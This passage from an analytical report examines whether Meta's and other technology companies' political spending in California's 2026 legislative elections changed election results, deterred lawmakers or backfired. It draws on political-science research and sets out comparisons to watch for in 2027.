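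Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) reached a more encouraging conclusion for advertisers in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*. They studied elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighboring counties in different television markets, which received different numbers of advertisements for the same race. Advertising had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races, and it worked mainly by persuading people, not by getting more of a party's supporters to vote. The study covered general elections for offices such as governor, attorney general and member of Congress. By extrapolation, the effects may be larger still for state legislative candidates, who are usually even less well known.

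Research on the top-two primary supports the idea that voters know little about these candidates. Just before California's June 2012 primary, Ahler, Citrin and Lenz randomly showed voters either the old party ballot or the new top-two ballot. Their paper, *Do Open Primaries Improve Representation?* (2016), found that moderate candidates did no better on the new ballot, largely because voters couldn't tell who the moderates were. Supporters of the top-two system had hoped it would elect more moderates. Well-funded advertising may help moderates more than the new ballot did, even when the ads are about housing and never mention ideology.

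Campaign spending may also have more effect than usual when two candidates from the same party face each other in November. Sparks (2018), in *Campaign Spending and the Top-Two Primary*, found that challengers gained more votes per dollar in these contests than in races between candidates from different parties. He studied the candidates' own spending, and voters may respond differently to a committee's attacks.

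The *Citizens United* ruling of 2010 provided a larger test because it struck down bans on independent spending by corporations in about half the states. Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, compared those states with the rest before and after the ruling. The ruling raised a Republican's chance of winning a seat in a state's lower house by about 4 percentage points on average, and by 10 or more in several states.

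California had no such ban, so it was one of the comparison states, and the study measured gains for a party rather than for one kind of Democrat over another. Still, its estimates give a sense of scale. If the committees' support raised twelve candidates' chances of winning by 4 percentage points each, the total gain would be about half a seat, and at 10 points each it would be a little over one seat.

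Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021) used the same comparison to study laws instead of elections. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* found that states that lost their bans later adopted more business-friendly policies on issues that affect companies broadly, but not on issues that matter little to companies. This is the best evidence that corporate spending can change state policy, but it doesn't show how. Companies may have helped elect friendlier legislators or made the existing ones more careful.

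By contrast, *Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) found no gain in share price for companies whose favored candidates barely won, relative to companies whose candidates barely lost. Investors should have bid up the first group's shares if having a favored candidate in office were worth much. But the study covered only contributions to candidates, which are small enough that a company may expect little in return. Meta's deposits were thousands of times larger than the contributions it could legally make to a legislator.

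### Does a large fund deter lawmakers?

Meta's money could affect policy without changing the result of any election. Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, told CalMatters that it has a "chilling effect" on legislators who have not been attacked, because the fund makes them worry about a future election. Josh Lowenthal, the Assembly member who later wrote AB 1709, said at an event in February that the technology industry's money frightened him. "The alarm bells should be on for all of us," he said, according to *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’*. Politico found that other people in Sacramento were already guessing who the targets would be.

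The Meta California committee's $20 million would have come to $200,000 per seat if spread evenly across the 100 legislative seats on the ballot in 2026, not enough to scare many people. But the committee could also spend $2 million in each of ten races. Legislators who didn't know which ten had a reason to be careful, and if they were all careful enough, the company would never have to spend the money.

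A threat like this depends on an example that people remember. In California's 2024 US Senate primary, a cryptocurrency super PAC spent $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter, a Democrat, who lost. In 2026 the industry's committee Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in Illinois, but she still won the Democratic nomination for the Senate, Fortune (2026) reported. Briceño's defeat is probably more relevant to California legislators, because she was running for the Legislature.

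The 2026 votes show little sign that legislators feared Meta. Lowenthal himself later wrote the bill that most directly threatened Instagram. No legislator in either house voted against AB 1709 on the floor, and only four voted against SB 1119 when the Assembly approved it. Any legislators who did fear Meta apparently either worried more about voting against children's safety or agreed with the bills.

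Twelve Assembly seats had no recorded vote on SB 1119, and some of those members may have been avoiding a fight with the industry. But members also miss votes because of illness or other business on a crowded last day, and the bill had 23 votes more than it needed. A better test would compare the senators who faced voters in 2026 with the half who did not, who under the deterrence theory should have been the bolder group. But AB 1709 passed the Senate 39 to 0, so that vote showed no difference between them.

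Deterrence could also work earlier, when legislators decide what to introduce and which amendments to accept. Two changes in 2026 look like possible examples:

- **AB 1709:** Lowenthal gave up the outright ban on accounts for children under 16 in late June, four weeks after outside groups had shown in District 67 what they could do to a candidate. But privacy and LGBTQ groups also objected to the ban, and EPIC, which favors regulation, helped with the amendments.
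- **SB 1119:** Its authors narrowed families' right to sue. OpenAI was lobbying on the bill at the time, and trade associations had been asking for changes for months, so ordinary lobbying is enough to explain it.

The unions' list also shrank to nine bills from the two dozen they had promised. Most ideas for bills fail in any year, and nobody has shown that Meta caused these to fail.

Meta's refunds are harder to fit with the theory that the money was meant to deter legislators. A deterrent fund should be large and visible when lawmakers vote, yet Meta took back $25 million from its committees in July and August, as the session neared its final votes. The press reported the refunds only in October, so many legislators probably still thought the committees had all their money. The refunds may not have weakened the deterrent even if legislators knew about them, because a company with $201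 billion in annual revenue can refill a committee in a day.

Money may also get legislators' attention without frightening them. Sean McMorris of Common Cause California told CalMatters that powerful interests gain some influence even when they lose elections. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) partly supports this. In the experiment, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials accepted three to four times as often when the request described the attendees as donors rather than constituents. The experiment did not test whether meetings change votes, and Meta already had access to Sacramento through its lobbyists. But most of what the industry won in 2026 came through amendments, which legislators usually negotiate in meetings.

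### Did technology money become a liability?

After the June primary, it seemed possible that the money was hurting the candidates it was supposed to help. Smith (2026), in *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged*, called the technology industry the clear loser. Mahan had conceded within half an hour of the polls closing, and Ethan Agarwal had lost badly to Ro Khanna. Mui, Gardiner and colleagues (2026), in *Tech ‘got spanked’ in this week’s primaries*, quoted Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist who worked on Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, who predicted that association with technology money was "increasingly going to become a problem."

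Polls give some reason to believe him. In March 2026, an NBC News poll found that 57 percent of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. *Tech Billionaires Have Poured Historic Sums Into California Races* (Greene, 2026) cites two more. In 2024, the Pew Research Center found that nearly 80 percent of Americans thought social media companies had too much influence in politics. In 2026, the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favors limits on campaign money, found that a large majority in both parties considers contributions from corporations and billionaires a leading cause of political corruption.

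These polls are national, and Californians may differ, partly because so many of them work for the companies in question. They also measure what people dislike, not what decides their vote. Kovacevich doubts that AI is a top priority for voters. He speaks for the industry and has an interest in that being true, but the results in legislative races support him. Wolffe found that the backlash against billionaires' spending did not reach those races, even though critics and some candidates tried to make it an issue.

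The June defeats were also poor tests of the money's effect, because Mahan and Agarwal were technology entrepreneurs with weak campaigns. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 News that donors had put a lot of money into two campaigns that "were not going well anyway." Neil Malhotra, a Stanford political economist, told Greene that being openly aligned with the industry may not help a California Democrat. Most of the legislative candidates the committees backed avoided that problem. They had made their careers in local government, and neither they nor the advertisements said much about technology.

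Distrust can hurt a candidate only if voters learn where the money came from, and someone usually has to pay to tell them. Elward and her union allies could afford to do so in Assembly District 12, where the money became a central issue and the candidate it supported lost. Briceño was attacked in much the same way but had far less help. The two races suggest that technology money is most likely to hurt the candidate it supports when opponents can afford to publicize it, but they can't prove this because the districts and candidates also differed.

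Ballot measures usually show public opinion more clearly, but none on the FPPC's November list concerned AI. The chatbot initiative that Common Sense Media and OpenAI withdrew would have been the first real test. Proposition 45, an environmental review measure that Sergey Brin's committee had given $10 million to support, was heading for defeat the day after the election, according to NextGen Policy's *NextGen California Congratulates Governor-Elect Becerra and State Legislators After Election Day* (2026). However, large contributions for and against it were almost equal, and few voters would have seen it as a question about technology.

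### What to look for in 2027

The effect of election spending on a vote in the Legislature depends on how much the money raised a candidate's chance of winning and how differently the defeated rival would have voted. If the technology committees raised nine winners' chances by 20 percentage points each, a generous assumption given the research, and every rival would have voted the opposite way, the spending would have changed an expected 1.8 votes across both houses.

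The nine winners would not have changed the outcome of the main votes of 2026. Even if all nine had already been in the Assembly, in place of members who voted for SB 1119, and had not voted for it themselves, the bill would still have passed with 55 votes. The Republicans' losses also hurt the industry on bills that divide the parties, because each Republican seat that went to a Democrat adds one more Democrat whom a company has to keep from voting yes.

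A small group of legislators has more influence in a committee, where two or three members can force an amendment. Any effect may therefore appear first in committee assignments at the start of the session, especially to the Assembly's privacy committee, and later in bills that die without a recorded vote in the appropriations committees.

On the floor, the fairest comparison is between new Democrats whom the committees backed and new Democrats from similar districts whom they didn't. Researchers should count a missing vote as a no, because it has the same effect. They also need to separate the influence of technology money from ordinary moderation, which some bills will do better than others:

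| Likely subject in 2027 | Result that would suggest an effect | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI in health care | Backed Democrats withhold votes from new versions of the two vetoed bills | They beat union candidates and may oppose union bills on any subject |
| Outside audits of frontier models | Backed Democrats vote for disclosure but not for mandatory audits | Moderates often dislike mandates on business |
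| Families' right to sue chatbot companies | Backed Democrats support safety rules but oppose lawsuits | Many business groups want to limit lawsuits |
| Parents' consent for app downloads | Candidates whom Meta's own committee backed support it more than those with help only from California Leads | Many parents want it too |

The last subject is the most revealing about Meta because its interests there conflict with those of Google, its partner in California Leads. A candidate who simply favors business would have no obvious reason to side with Meta over Google.

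Testing whether the spending deterred legislators requires a different comparison. Some who voted for strict technology bills in 2025 and 2026 can run again in 2028, while others can't because of term limits. If only the first group becomes more cautious on the same subjects, fear of the next campaign is a good explanation. California Leads has said it plans to be active in 2028, and Larsen told the New York Times that he expects Grow California to last for several election cycles, so legislators have reason to take the threat seriously.

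Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will make the final decision on any bills that pass. Labor and health groups gave far more to help elect him than Meta did, and Newsom, who did not owe his next job to either side, signed most of the unions' AI bills. A single veto of a union-backed AI bill would be weak evidence of Meta's influence, since governors veto bills for many reasons, including cost. The evidence would be stronger if Becerra repeatedly vetoed bills on audits, lawsuits and advertising rules while signing other union bills.
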